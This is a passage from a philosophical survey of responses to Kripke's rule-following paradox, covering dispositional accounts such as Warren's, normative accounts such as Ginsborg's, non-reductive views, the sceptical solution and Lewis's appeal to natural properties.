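Guardo tries to state ideal conditions without this presupposition and considers two proposals. In the first, the speaker lives long enough to finish the sum and has all the extra brain matter required. Guardo is willing to grant that the speaker would then answer with the sum, but the disposition belongs to the enlarged brain, not the speaker's actual one. The second proposal replaces the extra brain matter with a lifelong supply of paper and pencils. This keeps the speaker's own brain, though one might think that a human being who lived for billions of years would already be a rather different kind of creature. Extra paper also would not prevent errors such as Smith's failure to carry.

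Suppose someone did find ideal conditions that avoided both faults. Guardo asks why those conditions, and not the ones with paper and pencils, should determine what "+" means. It would be circular to answer that only those conditions lead the speaker to give sums, because that is a reason to choose them only if we already know that "+" refers to addition.

### Warren's stable dispositions

The most detailed recent defence is Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). Warren answers the finitude problem by distinguishing kinds of disposition according to how the speaker reaches an answer. Many people would say at once that 2 + 2 is 4, so they have a simple disposition to give that answer. Most would have to add 1,091 and 2,906 column by column to get 3,997, so they have a complex disposition to give that answer. They have neither kind of disposition for a sum too long to finish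 in a lifetime, but they are still disposed, for each column, to add its two digits and any carried 1, and to write down the result. Warren says that a speaker with all these linked dispositions has a composite disposition to give the answer.

This improves on Blackburn's proposal because the speaker already has each of the small dispositions, so nobody has to imagine a larger brain. Guardo finds it promising as a reply to the finitude problem, but he doubts that a composite disposition is a disposition to give the answer. He compares having a complex disposition to buying a house, and having a composite one to buying the bricks. The difference matters when the two conflict. Someone who reliably loses their place in forty-digit sums has a complex disposition to give a wrong answer but, because they can do every column separately, a composite disposition to give the right one. Guardo sees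 no reason why the composite disposition should count for more than the complex one. One may also wonder what makes the steps of a sum with a billion billion digits parts of a single answer, since the speaker will never put them together.

Warren's solution to the error problem is to count only some of the speaker's dispositions. He imposes the following conditions:

- Situations are normal when nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with their general cognitive functioning. They are not drunk or exhausted, for instance, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air.
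- A disposition is general when the speaker manifests it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
- An answer is stable when, as the speaker makes more and more independent attempts at the question, the proportion of other answers tends to zero.

On Warren's account, a speaker means addition by "+" if they have a general disposition to answer stably with the sum in normal situations. If someone forgets to carry a 1 in a long addition, Warren can call this a mistake because they would normally carry it and would get the sum if they checked. He explains what counts as interference without mentioning meaning, by appealing to the circumstances in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved. A speaker would give different answers without oxygen, but the presence of oxygen doesn't count as interference because humans evolved where it was plentiful.

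Most ordinary slips seem to fit this treatment. It does less well with Smith, who fails to carry even when sober and rested, and gets 28 again each time she checks. On Warren's conditions her disposition is general and stable, so she counts as meaning a function without carrying. Berg describes a similar speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms", but knows that they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. Warren's account implies that this speaker means "elm or beech" by "elm", though it is much more natural to say that the speaker often applies the word wrongly.

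Berg also argues that the stability condition does not exclude every deviant function. Suppose that a speaker answers 125 each time they attempt 68 + 57, and consider the hypothesis that "+" means quaddition on prime-numbered attempts and addition on the rest. The speaker's answers conflict with this hypothesis only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the share of attempts that conflict tends to zero, and the speaker follows the deviant rule as stably as Warren requires. Warren could reply that a word means whichever function best fits the speaker's answers, which here is addition. But if a speaker makes mistakes, a function that includes those mistakes will fit their answers better than the correct function does, so this reply would bring back the error problem.

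Alexander Miller's criticism applies even to speakers who always give sums. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Miller and Olivia Sultanescu imagine a speaker, Jones, who satisfies all of Warren's conditions. Jones might mean addition and be answering correctly, or she might mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly whenever it differs from addition. There are infinitely many such functions, and the description of normal situations would have to exclude them all. Miller and Sultanescu do not see how it could do so without specifying that Jones means addition, or at least a function with the same values.

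A dispositionalist may find this unfair. If meaning addition consists in having the disposition that Warren describes, then Jones cannot have the disposition and mean something else. Anyone who insists that she can is assuming that the theory is false. This reply seems reasonable, but it depends on identifying meaning with these particular dispositions, which the dispositionalist still has to justify.

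### Why some dispositions and not others

Guardo calls the demand for such a reason the privilege argument, and he develops it from remarks by Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi. A speaker may be disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 when sober and 5 when on LSD. The speaker has both dispositions now, just as a person can be disposed to do a favour when asked politely and to refuse when asked rudely. Warren holds that only the sober disposition bears on what "+" means, and Guardo asks what gives it that privilege.

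The dispositionalist cannot justify relying on the sober dispositions by saying that the speaker gets sums right when sober, because that would be circular. The answer 125 is right only if "+" means addition, and according to the theory "+" means addition only if the sober dispositions are the ones that count. The fact that we usually speak while sober does not obviously help either. The conditions in which people usually use a word need not be the conditions in which they use it correctly, and Guardo thinks the dispositionalist needs an argument to connect them.

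The objection would stand even if Warren had completely solved the finitude and error problems. He would then have shown that we are not hopelessly wrong about most of our words if the correct use of a word is the one we are disposed to make in the conditions he specifies. But he would not have given us a reason to accept that account of correct use. Guardo says he asks no more of dispositionalists than we ask of anyone who reduces one thing to another. Neuroscientists who identify stored general knowledge with states of the neocortex can cite evidence from brain injuries and brain imaging. Identifying water with H₂O explains why water becomes less dense as it freezes. A dispositional theory should similarly explain why having a certain disposition makes some answers correct.

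Warren admits that speakers can make mistakes even in normal situations. Berg takes this as conceding a standard of correctness apart from the speaker's dispositions, and objects that Warren tries to eliminate errors instead of explaining what makes them errors. The objection seems too strong for occasional slips, which Warren can identify by comparing them with what the speaker would say in most normal situations. But Smith and the person who confuses elms with beeches would not give better answers in most normal situations, so Warren can't identify their errors this way.

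In his 2023 paper, Guardo raises a further objection based on grus, his rival to plus that changes with time. He argues that a speaker's past disposition to answer 112 to 56 + 56 did not have enough structure to favour plus over grus unless it included some reference to time. If dispositionalists insist that it did, he thinks they beg the question. The speaker's present disposition to say 112 doesn't settle the matter, since the sceptic wants to know whether that answer fits what the speaker meant before.

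### All of a speaker's dispositions together

Henry Jackman replies that Kripke attacked only an atomistic form of the dispositional view, on which the meaning of each expression depends on a disposition to use that expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jackman's alternative as holistic, because all of a speaker's dispositions together determine what they mean by each word. Jackman believes that such a view survives Kripke's objections.

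Smith's case shows why this might help. She answers 28 to 19 + 19, but she may have many other dispositions that conflict with that answer. If she pushed together two heaps of 19 marbles and counted them, she would get 38. She might agree that adding 19 to a number should never give less than adding 10 to it, yet she would answer 29 to 19 + 10. If someone showed her these conflicts, she might well cross out the 28. An interpreter who considered everything she would say and do could reasonably conclude that she means addition but makes a habitual error.

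This is a better account of Smith than Warren can give, and it is closer to how people decide what someone means. But the interpreter has to decide which of her dispositions should give way, and might instead conclude that she means addition when she counts marbles and another function when she works on paper. If the interpreter rejects this because the first interpretation makes her right more often, they are relying on a notion of correctness that the theory was supposed to provide. Guardo's question about privilege therefore comes up again for the method of weighing dispositions. Smith also still has no dispositions about inaccessible numbers, even when all her dispositions are considered together. She may assent to the general statement that every sum of two numbers is at least as large as either of them, which the new quus violates, but the sceptic can reinterpret her "every" as covering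 only accessible numbers.

### Asking for less

Paul Horwich, whose *Meaning* (1998) develops a dispositional theory, thinks Kripke's demand is too strong and rejects the "read off" test, which Boghossian restates in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*. Horwich holds that a basic regularity in how people use a word constitutes its meaning, and that a separate, trivial principle connects meaning to correct application. If a word means dog, it applies to dogs. If "+" means plus, the correct answer to "x + y = ?" is the sum of x and y, however large the numbers are. So the regularity only has to give "+" the meaning plus. It need not contain an answer for inaccessible numbers, because the trivial principle determines which answers are correct.

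Horwich is surely right that what constitutes a fact need not resemble it. But equally trivial principles hold for other meanings. If "+" means the new quus, the correct answer is 5 for inaccessible numbers. The sceptic will ask why the regularity in the speaker's use gives "+" one of these meanings and not the other, when both functions fit everything the speaker would say. One could answer that plus is the more natural function, as David Lewis proposed, but that relies on something beyond the speaker's dispositions.

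Guardo (2025), in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, concedes much more to the sceptic than Horwich does. He accepts the sceptic's conclusion that nobody intends anything by a word and that there are no criteria for using words correctly, but he denies that this makes communication impossible. He proposes that we think of meaning in terms of agreement between people's dispositions or, for a speaker in isolation, the stability of that speaker's own dispositions. A bookseller and a customer who would both answer 125 to 68 + 57 can settle a bill whether or not some further fact makes 125 the correct answer.

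Guardo avoids his own objection to Warren because he does not claim that any dispositions make answers correct, so he need not say which ones do. But he no longer meets Kripke's conditions. If everyone in a town forgot to carry, they would agree that 19 + 19 is 28, and Guardo could not say that they were all misapplying "+". He could say that they would have trouble when they traded with the next town or counted their marbles. Some philosophers will think we never needed more than this from the notion of a mistake. Others will think he has described how people manage without meaning but has not explained what meaning is.

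### What dispositions settle

Even if none of the repairs works, dispositions rule out more functions than past answers do. Before anyone asked about 68 + 57, the speaker in Kripke's story was already disposed to answer 125. This distinguishes them from someone disposed to answer 5, even if the two had identical histories. The adding network and the saturating network differ in the same way. The original quus function therefore doesn't describe what the speaker would do, and the sceptic has to turn to functions that differ from addition only at inaccessible numbers. If we only want to predict the speaker's answers, it makes no difference whether we use addition or one of these functions.

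For accessible numbers, a complete list of a speaker's dispositions would include every answer they would give in every condition. Smith's list would include 28 for 19 + 19, 29 for 19 + 10, and the 38 she would reach for 19 + 19 by counting marbles. Nothing on the list would mark the 28 as an error. Her teacher could use the list to predict which sums she will get wrong, but only by comparing it with an addition table, and the list does not determine that this is the right table to use.

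## What a speaker ought to say: normative accounts

Smith's teacher needs an addition table because a list of what Smith will say leaves out what she should say. Kripke thought this omission was enough to rule out dispositional accounts. On page 37 of his book, he supposes that he means addition by "+" and asks what follows about his answer to 68 + 57. A dispositionalist holds that he will say 125. Kripke objects that he may not, since he could make a mistake or find the sum too hard, but that he should say 125 if he intends to accord with what he meant by "+" in the past. In *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, Ginsborg (2012) treats this passage as the classic statement of the thesis that meaning is normative.

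Set out in steps, the argument against dispositions is roughly this:

1. If a speaker means addition by "+", they ought to answer 125 to 68 + 57, and there is a similar truth about every other sum.
2. Whatever fact constitutes their meaning addition has to account for these truths.
3. A disposition to answer 125 implies at most that they will answer 125, not that they ought to.
4. So meaning addition does not consist in a disposition.

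Boghossian put the third step in nearly these words in 1989. The argument does not depend on large numbers or on mistakes. A speaker with unlimited time and memory who always gave the correct sum of any two numbers, whatever her condition, would have dispositions that fit addition and no other function, so she would escape the finitude and error problems. But it still does not seem to follow that she ought to give the sum just because she always does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this line of thought with J. L. Mackie's argument that moral judgements are false because moral properties would be too strange to fit into the world.

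### Correct answers and obligations

One normative claim about meaning is that if "green" means green, speakers ought to apply it to green things and only to them. The first half of this is too strong, since nobody has a duty to call every leaf green. Daniel Whiting, who has defended the normativity of meaning, holds a weaker view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a word's meaning permits speakers to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, though other considerations can override both the permission and the obligation. A speaker may call a green leaf green or say nothing about it, but must not call a ripe tomato green without a good reason.

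An obligation can be outweighed and still be an obligation. Someone who breaks a lunch date to drive a neighbour to hospital did have an obligation to turn up. Whiting can likewise grant that people often have excellent reasons to misapply words, in jokes and plays for instance, and still insist that they also have a reason not to.

Kathrin Glüer, Anandi Hattiangadi and Åsa Wikforss reject even this weaker form of the thesis. As Ginsborg reconstructs the critics' case, "ought" can mean either of two things here, and neither is a problem for a dispositionalist. Saying that a bookseller ought to answer 125 may mean that he has good reason to. He usually does, because he has moral reasons to tell the truth and will lose customers if he uses "+" in a way that nobody else does. Ginsborg calls these reasons "extrinsic", a word she borrows from Akeel Bilgrami, because the bookseller would have them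 whatever made "+" mean addition, even if it were a disposition.

Alternatively, the claim may be only that 125 is the correct answer, where "correct" means "true". David Papineau calls truth a descriptive property, like the speed of a car or a person's celibacy. A dispositionalist can accept the claim in this sense. If some disposition makes "+" stand for addition, then "68 + 57 = 125" is true and "68 + 57 = 5" is false, without any further fact about anyone's duties.

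This reply is powerful because it shows that "ought" probably changes its meaning between steps of the argument. The first step is true of meaning as such if "ought" means "would be correct to", but the third is obvious only if it means "has reason to". If "ought" means "would be correct to" in the third step as well, that step claims that a disposition to answer 125 does not settle that 125 is correct, and we need the finitude and error problems again to support this claim. In 1989 Boghossian moved directly from conditions of correct use to truths about how a speaker should use a word, but he later joined the critics.

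Lying seems to me to count against Whiting's version too, though this is hard to prove. A shop assistant who says that $68 and $57 come to $135, and pockets the extra ten dollars, means what everyone else means by the words, and the fraud depends on his doing so. He ought not to say this, but the theft and the lie explain why, and it is hard to see that he has also broken a rule that comes from the meaning of "+". Reiland helpfully distinguishes misusing a word from using it with its proper meaning but getting the facts wrong, as someone does who sees a realistic sculpture of a table and says "This is a table."

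Some normativists extend the thesis to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* describes versions on which a state has content only if certain norms are in force. The shop assistant example has no counterpart for belief, since nobody can believe that 68 + 57 is 135 for the sake of ten dollars. But if it is wrong to believe a falsehood, this may be because of what belief is for rather than because of its content. Someone can wonder whether 68 + 57 is 135, or imagine that it is, without any fault, even though the content is the same.

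Hattiangadi answered Whiting's defence in *Some more thoughts on semantic oughts* (2009). Normativists also disagree among themselves. In *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, Whiting admits that it is not always clear what their thesis amounts to, and defends one conception of it against another. Baker adapts a thought experiment from ethics to look for evidence that the concept of meaning is normative. Suppose that people on a distant planet use "good" to guide their lives much as we do, but apply it in response to different properties. Most of us feel that they disagree with us about what is good, rather than talking about something else, which suggests that "good" has a normative role beyond whatever it describes. Baker argues that similar stories about the word "meaning" do not produce a similar reaction, so they provide no evidence that the concept of meaning is normative.

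### What is left of Kripke's demand

If the critics are right, Kripke loses his shortest argument. He can no longer dismiss a candidate fact merely because it describes how things are, so a brain state or a set of weights could in principle be the fact he was asking for. But the extensionality condition still applies in full. As long as some answers are correct and others are not, something has to determine which, and the speaker's dispositions did not do so for inaccessible numbers or for Smith's carrying.

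Some of the "ought" can also be kept, because Kripke's own sentence is conditional. He should answer 125 *if* he intends to accord with his past meaning. Ordinary facts can make a conditional "ought" true. If you want to catch the 9.15 train, for example, you ought to leave now because of the timetable. Similarly, if "+" stood for addition before, a speaker who wants to go on using it as before ought to answer 125. We still need a fact about what "+" stood for, but that fact need not itself be normative.

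Claudine Verheggen resists this deflation. She holds that facts about meaning have such conditional consequences essentially, whereas natural facts have them only by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places her view between the two camps. Her view has some plausibility. A trainspotter and a historian use a timetable for different purposes, and many people have no use for one, but it is hard to conceive of someone who means something by a word and is indifferent to using it correctly. Perhaps Kripke was right that meaning has a normative side but wrong about where it lies. Ginsborg locates it in the attitude that speakers take to their own answers.

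### Ginsborg's primitive ought

Ginsborg agrees with the critics that the meaning of a word does not give anyone even a weak reason to use it. She also rejects Kripke's idea that something in the speaker's mind gives instructions. She thinks this idea is already the beginning of a philosophical theory, so it is unfair to use it against dispositionalists as though it were common sense. It also leads back to the regress of interpretations. But she does not accept that "correct" can then only mean "true".

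Ginsborg adapts an example from Wittgenstein. A builder shouts "Slab!" and his assistant brings a slab. At other times the builder points to something under a tarpaulin, and the assistant lifts the cover and says "Slab" if there is a slab underneath. The assistant's reliable utterances indicate slabs as smoke indicates fire, but an automaton or a man under hypnosis could produce the same sounds on the same occasions, and we would not credit either with meaning slab by "slab". She thinks they lack understanding and respond blindly or, in Kripke's phrase, like a jack-in-the-box.

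A dispositionalist will say that understanding is just more of the same disposition. Ginsborg finds this puzzling because meaning differs from the usual subjects of reduction. Water is H₂O whether or not anyone recognises it as water, but "slab" cannot mean slab in the assistant's own speech unless he understands it to mean slab. His disposition would therefore have to both constitute the fact that the word means slab and enable him to grasp that fact.

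Ginsborg's solution is to add an attitude. The assistant is disposed to say "Slab" when he uncovers a slab, and he also takes this to be the appropriate thing to say. He doesn't work this out from a rule or from a prior grasp of what the word means. Ginsborg calls this ought "primitive" and illustrates it with a child who watches an adult sorting green beads into a box and joins in. The child may not know the word "green" or have the concept, but when she adds another green bead, she has a sense that it belongs there and that the blue ones do not. Ginsborg suggests that training in language draws on this same sense. In the case of "+", a speaker who answers 125 to 68 + 57 also takes 125 to be the appropriate answer, without consulting anything to establish that it is.

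This ought is unusually thin, because the assistant who brings a slab does not regard the other stones as wrong, only as lacking the slab's fitness. A response can be wrong only once the sounds have meaning, and they get that meaning partly from his attitude that the slab is fitting. The ought also belongs to the point of view of someone using the word. A person who remarks in English that Germans apply "happy" to happy things is reporting on German speakers and takes no stand on how the word ought to be used. Ginsborg thinks the critics of normativity have discussed every word in this way, as outsiders, which is why they found nothing more to correctness than truth.

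Ginsborg rejects the proposal that the assistant's sense of fitness is a belief that what he says is true. On that proposal, he understands that "slab" means slab, sees that the stone is a slab, and infers that he has spoken truly. On her view, a dispositionalist can't appeal to this inference, because for a dispositionalist, understanding the word and accepting that the stone is a slab both amount, in this case, to saying "Slab" in front of it. The assistant therefore has no separate premises to combine. Taking himself to be right is then just saying the word, so the proposal leaves out the attitude it was meant to explain.

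Her account separates a speaker from a parrot better than a bare disposition does, but it is less successful at settling which function the speaker means. She holds that the uses a speaker is disposed to make, and to regard as appropriate, fix the extension of a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, citing work by Verheggen among others, that such a pattern of use still fits more than one interpretation. Suppose that the assistant says "Slab" only to slabs and feels each time that the word fits. His pattern suits the meaning *slab*, but it also suits *slab on Earth or pillar on the Moon*, since he will never be in a position to judge whether the word fits a pillar on the Moon. Likewise, a feeling that 125 is appropriate suits plus no better than it suits a version of quus that differs from plus only at inaccessible numbers.

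If Ginsborg appeals to the speaker's dispositions to break the tie, she inherits the problems of dispositional accounts. When Smith answers 28 to 19 + 19, she takes 28 to be the appropriate answer. So Ginsborg seems to have to count 28 as a correct use of Smith's "+", as the simple dispositional theory did. Ginsborg does appeal to ideal conditions, but Reiland reports that Miller charges these with circularity too.

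Reiland also describes an attempt to apply Kripke's argument to the attitude itself. To take an answer to be "quorrect" is to take it to be correct until some time t and not correct afterwards, and a sceptic may ask why the assistant's attitude is not of this kind. Ginsborg answers that correctness is a special case that permits no such variant. This seems too quick without further explanation, and Reiland suggests that she might look for one in evolution. His own doubt is about deliberate misuse, as when someone calls a table an artwork to deceive a visitor. The speaker is not exercising a disposition to say "artwork" in response to artworks, and doesn't regard the word as fitting, so it is unclear why the word has its usual meaning when they say it. He concludes that Ginsborg's account applies better to thoughts and to continuing a series than to speech.

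Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, also explains meaning through norms, but he makes them social. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argues that what someone means by an utterance depends on what they commit themselves to by making it and what entitles them to make it, and that people keep track of these commitments in one another. Whiting agrees that meaning is normative but objects that this account leaves only noises and marks under normative constraints. We can specify which noises entitle a speaker to make which others, but the specification, like Ginsborg's pattern, may fit several interpretations.

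### Meaning as a basic fact

If neither dispositions nor norms single out addition, perhaps it was a mistake to try to reduce meaning addition to something else. On a non-reductive view, we cannot explain the fact that a speaker means plus without already mentioning meaning or understanding. Non-reductionists can still accept that meaning is connected with other things.

Kripke gives this view little more than two pages. He calls it desperate because it leaves the primitive state "completely mysterious". The state isn't a sensation or a disposition, yet speakers are confident that they are in it. He also objects that the state would have to fit inside a finite mind, and he thinks we cannot conceive of a finite state that nobody could interpret in a quus-like way.

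Neither complaint is decisive. Colin McGinn points out that the sceptic's argument depends on a premise Kripke never defends, that facts about meaning reduce to other facts. He adds that Kripke is happy to treat meaning as irreducible in his earlier book on reference, *Naming and Necessity*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian thinks Kripke needs to show that irreducible facts about meaning would be objectionably strange, and hasn't done so.

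Crispin Wright gave a more specific answer to the complaint about finite minds by appealing to ordinary intentions. A person who intends to reply to every email promptly has an intention that applies to messages nobody has written yet, and we do not usually find this baffling. A speaker might similarly intend to give the sum whenever someone asks for one. In *Blind Rule-Following*, Boghossian (2012) accepts this reply to Kripke, but only after removing an apparent circle. Suppose people think in an inner language, and its expressions get their meaning because the thinker follows rules for using them. Then rules require intentions, intentions require meaningful inner expressions, and those expressions require rules. Boghossian rejects the last step. Nobody follows rules for their inner expressions in the way they follow a rule about email, since nobody has access to such expressions, and ordinary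 people don't know whether they exist. The content of thought can then be basic, and the meaning of words can depend on it.

John McDowell thinks we should not try to answer Kripke's question. On his reading of Wittgenstein, the paradox depends on the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before anything can accord or conflict with it. Without that assumption, there is no paradox to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to a closely related view of Barry Stroud's, and the objection seems equally good against McDowell. It is that one can reject the picture of an inner item that issues instructions and still ask what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect.

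A non-reductionist, who holds that nothing further makes it true that a speaker means plus, may have to accept that two people could be alike in every physical respect, and in everything they would ever say, while one meant plus and the other quus. This follows from Boghossian's argument, based on the finitude problem, that if meaning is determinate, it does not supervene on anything non-semantic. William Child denies that a non-reductionist has to go so far. Perhaps exact duplicates must mean the same thing, even though we can never explain semantic facts in terms of physical ones. Child's position is easier to believe, but it brings back the question of which physical facts make the difference, and how they make it true that a speaker means plus rather than quus.

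Miller (2024), in *Wittgenstein and the possibility of meaning*, tries to be more informative without giving a reduction. On his account, to understand an expression is to intend to exercise one's ability to use it in accordance with the relevant standard of correctness. It is a primitive fact about a speaker that their intention with "+" involves addition and not quaddition. People come to have such intentions because they share ways of reacting that make training work, so a child taught to add with a few dozen examples nearly always goes on to add. Miller's account explains how someone comes to mean plus, but it doesn't try to explain what meaning plus consists in, and it distinguishes an intention to add from an intention to quadd only by describing the first as an intention to add.

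Non-reductionists still have to explain how speakers know, without inference, what they mean. Wright, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats as non-reductive, proposes that a person's best judgement about what they intend determines what they intend, rather than merely detecting it. This would explain why people can speak with authority about their own intentions, but Boghossian doubts that it can work in general. The judgement that one means addition also has a content, and if judgements constitute all contents, another judgement must constitute that one.

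### How a rule guides

Wright (2012) distinguishes the question of which rule someone has been following from the question of what that rule requires of them in the present case. Kripke's sceptic asks the first. If a speaker has, as a basic fact, the intention to answer every question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum, that intention settles the first question, but it is less clear whether it settles the second.

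Boghossian begins from what it takes to follow a rule in the ordinary sense. Behaviour that merely fits the rule, like the falling stone's, is not enough. Nor is it enough that the rule applies. Nora bets all her money on 36 at roulette because of a hunch, and we can criticise her by the standards of good evidence, but she was not trying to follow those standards or any others. Boghossian therefore proposes four conditions:

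- Acceptance: the person has in some way accepted the rule.
- Correctness: the person acts correctly, relative to that acceptance, if they do what the rule calls for when it applies.
- Explanation: their acceptance of the rule explains what they do.
- Rationalisation: their acceptance of the rule makes what they do reasonable from their point of view.

Even a bad rule can meet the last condition. A gambler who bets heavily on black after a long run of reds, on the rule that black must be due, is not justified, but his bet makes sense given the rule. Boghossian thinks Kripke should have written "rationalise" where he wrote "justify". Boghossian allows that a calculator meets the first three conditions, since its programming explains its answers, but it has no reasons for them. The same is presumably true of the adding network, even if its developers or users supply a norm for it.

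The difficulty is in how the speaker's intention could explain and rationalise their answer. The intention is general and does not mention 68 or 57. To act on it, the speaker must apparently notice that someone has asked for 68 + 57, combine this with the intention, and conclude that they should answer with the sum of those two numbers. This is an inference, even if it is quick and unreflective, and Boghossian regards inference as a prime example of following a rule. The rule here takes one from "If C, do A" and "C" to "do A". To follow it, the speaker would have to infer what it requires in the present case, which means following another rule, and so on. Nobody could start following a rule if doing so always required an inference and every inference required following a rule.

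Boghossian finds this problem in section 219 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein imagines a rule whose meaning already traces out every step through the whole of space, and asks how that would help. Such a rule would fully answer Kripke's sceptic, but Boghossian thinks it would still leave the speaker unable to get from the rule to the step. He concludes that we face an antinomy, because we can't make sense of rule-following but can't coherently give up the idea either. Dispositions don't resolve it, because they cannot guide a speaker.

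Wright reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. We can explain an act by citing a rule and the fact that the circumstances meet its conditions only if the person can recognise those circumstances without using the rule. To apply the rule for "red", for instance, they would already have to be able to think of things as red. So this kind of explanation cannot work for the most basic words, and Wright accepts that nothing really guides us in using them.

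Miller denies that any inference is needed between accepting a rule and applying it, because someone trained in a practice goes straight from the rule and the circumstances to the act. Reiland objects that the intention and the belief about the circumstances seem to support the conclusion, not just cause it. He prefers to question whether inference involves following a rule, and I think he is right to. A person who sees that the shop shuts at six and that it is now seven can conclude that it is shut without consulting a principle of logic. If inference does not require following a rule, the regress stops at its first step. This removes the reason for thinking that no general intention could guide a particular answer, though it does not explain what makes an inference reasonable.

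### Agreement with a community

Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact makes "Jones means addition by '+'" true. Kripke calls a solution that makes this concession "sceptical", and one that identifies such a fact "straight". His model for the sceptical solution is Hume, who could find no necessary connection between a cause and its effect, and who explained our talk of causes by the habits we form when one kind of event regularly follows another. The sceptical solution likewise replaces the question of what makes the sentence about Jones true with the question of when we are entitled to say it.

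According to Kripke, we may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and his wrong answers are not bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be bizarre, but answering 115 would not, because we recognise it as the result of our own procedure without the carried 1. Smith therefore counts as meaning addition, since she agrees with us except where a sum requires carrying. This verdict fits what we would ordinarily say about her better than the simple dispositional theory or Warren's does. Crediting people with addition is also useful, because a customer who wants five apples needs to know which grocers will count and charge as she would.

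The solution gives the community a role in licensing what we say, but it does not define the right answer as whatever most people would give. That definition would be a straight solution, with a community's dispositions in place of a speaker's, and it would fail in the same ways, since humanity as a whole cannot add inaccessible numbers either. Kripke does conclude, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that there can be no private language. If we consider a person in isolation, and not as someone whose answers we could compare with ours, we have nothing to license the claim that they mean one thing or another.

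One can believe that language is social without accepting the sceptical solution. Verheggen distinguishes two kinds of view about what having a first language requires. On communitarian views, speakers must mean by their words what others in some community mean by them. On interpersonalist views, they need only have used some of their words to communicate with others. Verheggen defends the interpersonalist kind with an argument adapted from Donald Davidson. To have standards of correctness, a person must be aware that they could be mistaken, and Verheggen thinks they can get this awareness only by talking with someone else about things both can observe. Two people could meet this condition while using their words quite differently. But it is a condition for meaning anything at all, and doesn't determine whether a given speaker means plus.

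Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller have all objected that versions of the sceptical solution presuppose the facts they deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this objection to two readings of the solution, one of which treats all ascriptions of meaning as false but useful. On that reading, our use of these ascriptions depends on our complying with a norm, such as the one about agreement with the community. But the sceptic argued that there are no facts about what complies with a norm, so we cannot appeal to that norm to sustain our talk of meaning.

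Most readers take Kripke's Wittgenstein to hold instead that ascriptions of meaning do not state facts but have some other use. The article's example of a sentence with another use is Glenn's "Let's write a fugue!", which expresses a plan. It may be correct for Glenn to say this if and only if he plans to write a fugue, or if and only if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date and a novel from then on. Unless something about Glenn or his community rules out the second condition, his sentence has no definite use. The same is true of "Jones means addition by '+'". Our policy might be to say it when Jones agrees with us, or when he agrees with us until the end of the year and disagrees after that, and everything we have done so far fits both policies.

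The charge seems strong to me because it needs only the weakest notion of correctness, one that must apply even to a sentence that states no fact, if the sentence has a use. Allan Gibbard, who treats claims about meaning as expressing plans, has tried to answer a version of it by comparing meaning with ethics. A hedonist can say that being good consists in being pleasurable, and so identify goodness with a natural property, while holding that in saying this he expresses an attitude and does not describe anything. Gibbard thinks we can treat meaning in the same way. But the hedonist can point to pleasure, and to complete the parallel Gibbard needs a natural property in which meaning addition could plausibly consist. The failure to find such a property made the sceptical solution attractive.

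George Wilson avoids the charge by keeping facts about meaning and rejecting only the belief that past meaning settles later correct use, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Kripke, calls classical realism. Wilson holds that what we mean by a word is settled only over time, so he can still say that people mean addition by "+". But if nobody had yet settled how the sign applied to numbers as large as 68 and 57, it is hard to see how 125 could already have been the correct answer when the speaker in Kripke's story first gave it.

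## Whether the simplest continuation is the one that was meant

People new to quus often object that nobody would mean anything so contrived when plus fits the same answers and is simpler. Kripke's reply, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Wittgenstein on Rules*, is that we can prefer the simpler of two hypotheses only if we understand what each of them states. A detective who prefers a lone burglar to a conspiracy of nine knows what would make either story true. The sceptic asks what would make it true that a speaker meant plus, and until somebody answers, the simplicity of that hypothesis is no reason to believe it. So simplicity can help only if it is part of what makes the speaker mean plus, rather than just evidence that they did. The philosopher David Lewis proposed such an account.

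### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis held that every set of actual and possible things has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). He therefore needed a way to separate the few properties that matter to science, which he called natural, from the rest. Naturalness comes in degrees. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, being negatively charged is far more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

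Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses this distinction to explain what gives thoughts their content. An interpreter who knows all the causes and effects of a person's inner states still has to work out which are beliefs or desires, and what they are about. The interpretation must fit the person's behaviour, so a state that typically makes a hand go up is a good candidate for the intention to raise it. But far too many interpretations fit, because bizarre beliefs can be combined with bizarre desires to predict the same behaviour. Lewis therefore adds a presumption that people have reasonable attitudes. For example, they want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case a life of an even number of weeks. In his view, this presumption depends on some properties being more natural than others.

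Lewis then applies it to Kripke's puzzle. Adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding is doing something different, and nothing in the speaker amounts to an intention to do something different. Neither operation is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction". People can still intend to quadd. Lewis imagines someone who decides to do so to tease the philosophers, but that person has to think or say something that fits badly with an intention to add. Kripke's sceptic looked for a fact in favour of plus and found none. On Lewis's account, if a speaker's states fit both interpretations equally well, the speaker means plus by default.

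This account deals with inaccessible numbers better than any dispositional theory did, because it doesn't require the speaker to have dispositions about them. It may also help with Smith, who never carries. The function that fits her answers depends on our habit of writing numbers in base ten, so it is presumably a less natural operation on numbers than addition. An interpreter could therefore conclude that she means addition, even though addition fits her answers poorly. Lewis accepts that naturalness and fit have to be traded against each other, but he doesn't specify how much misfit a given gain in naturalness can outweigh, and Smith's case depends on that.

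### Knowing what one means

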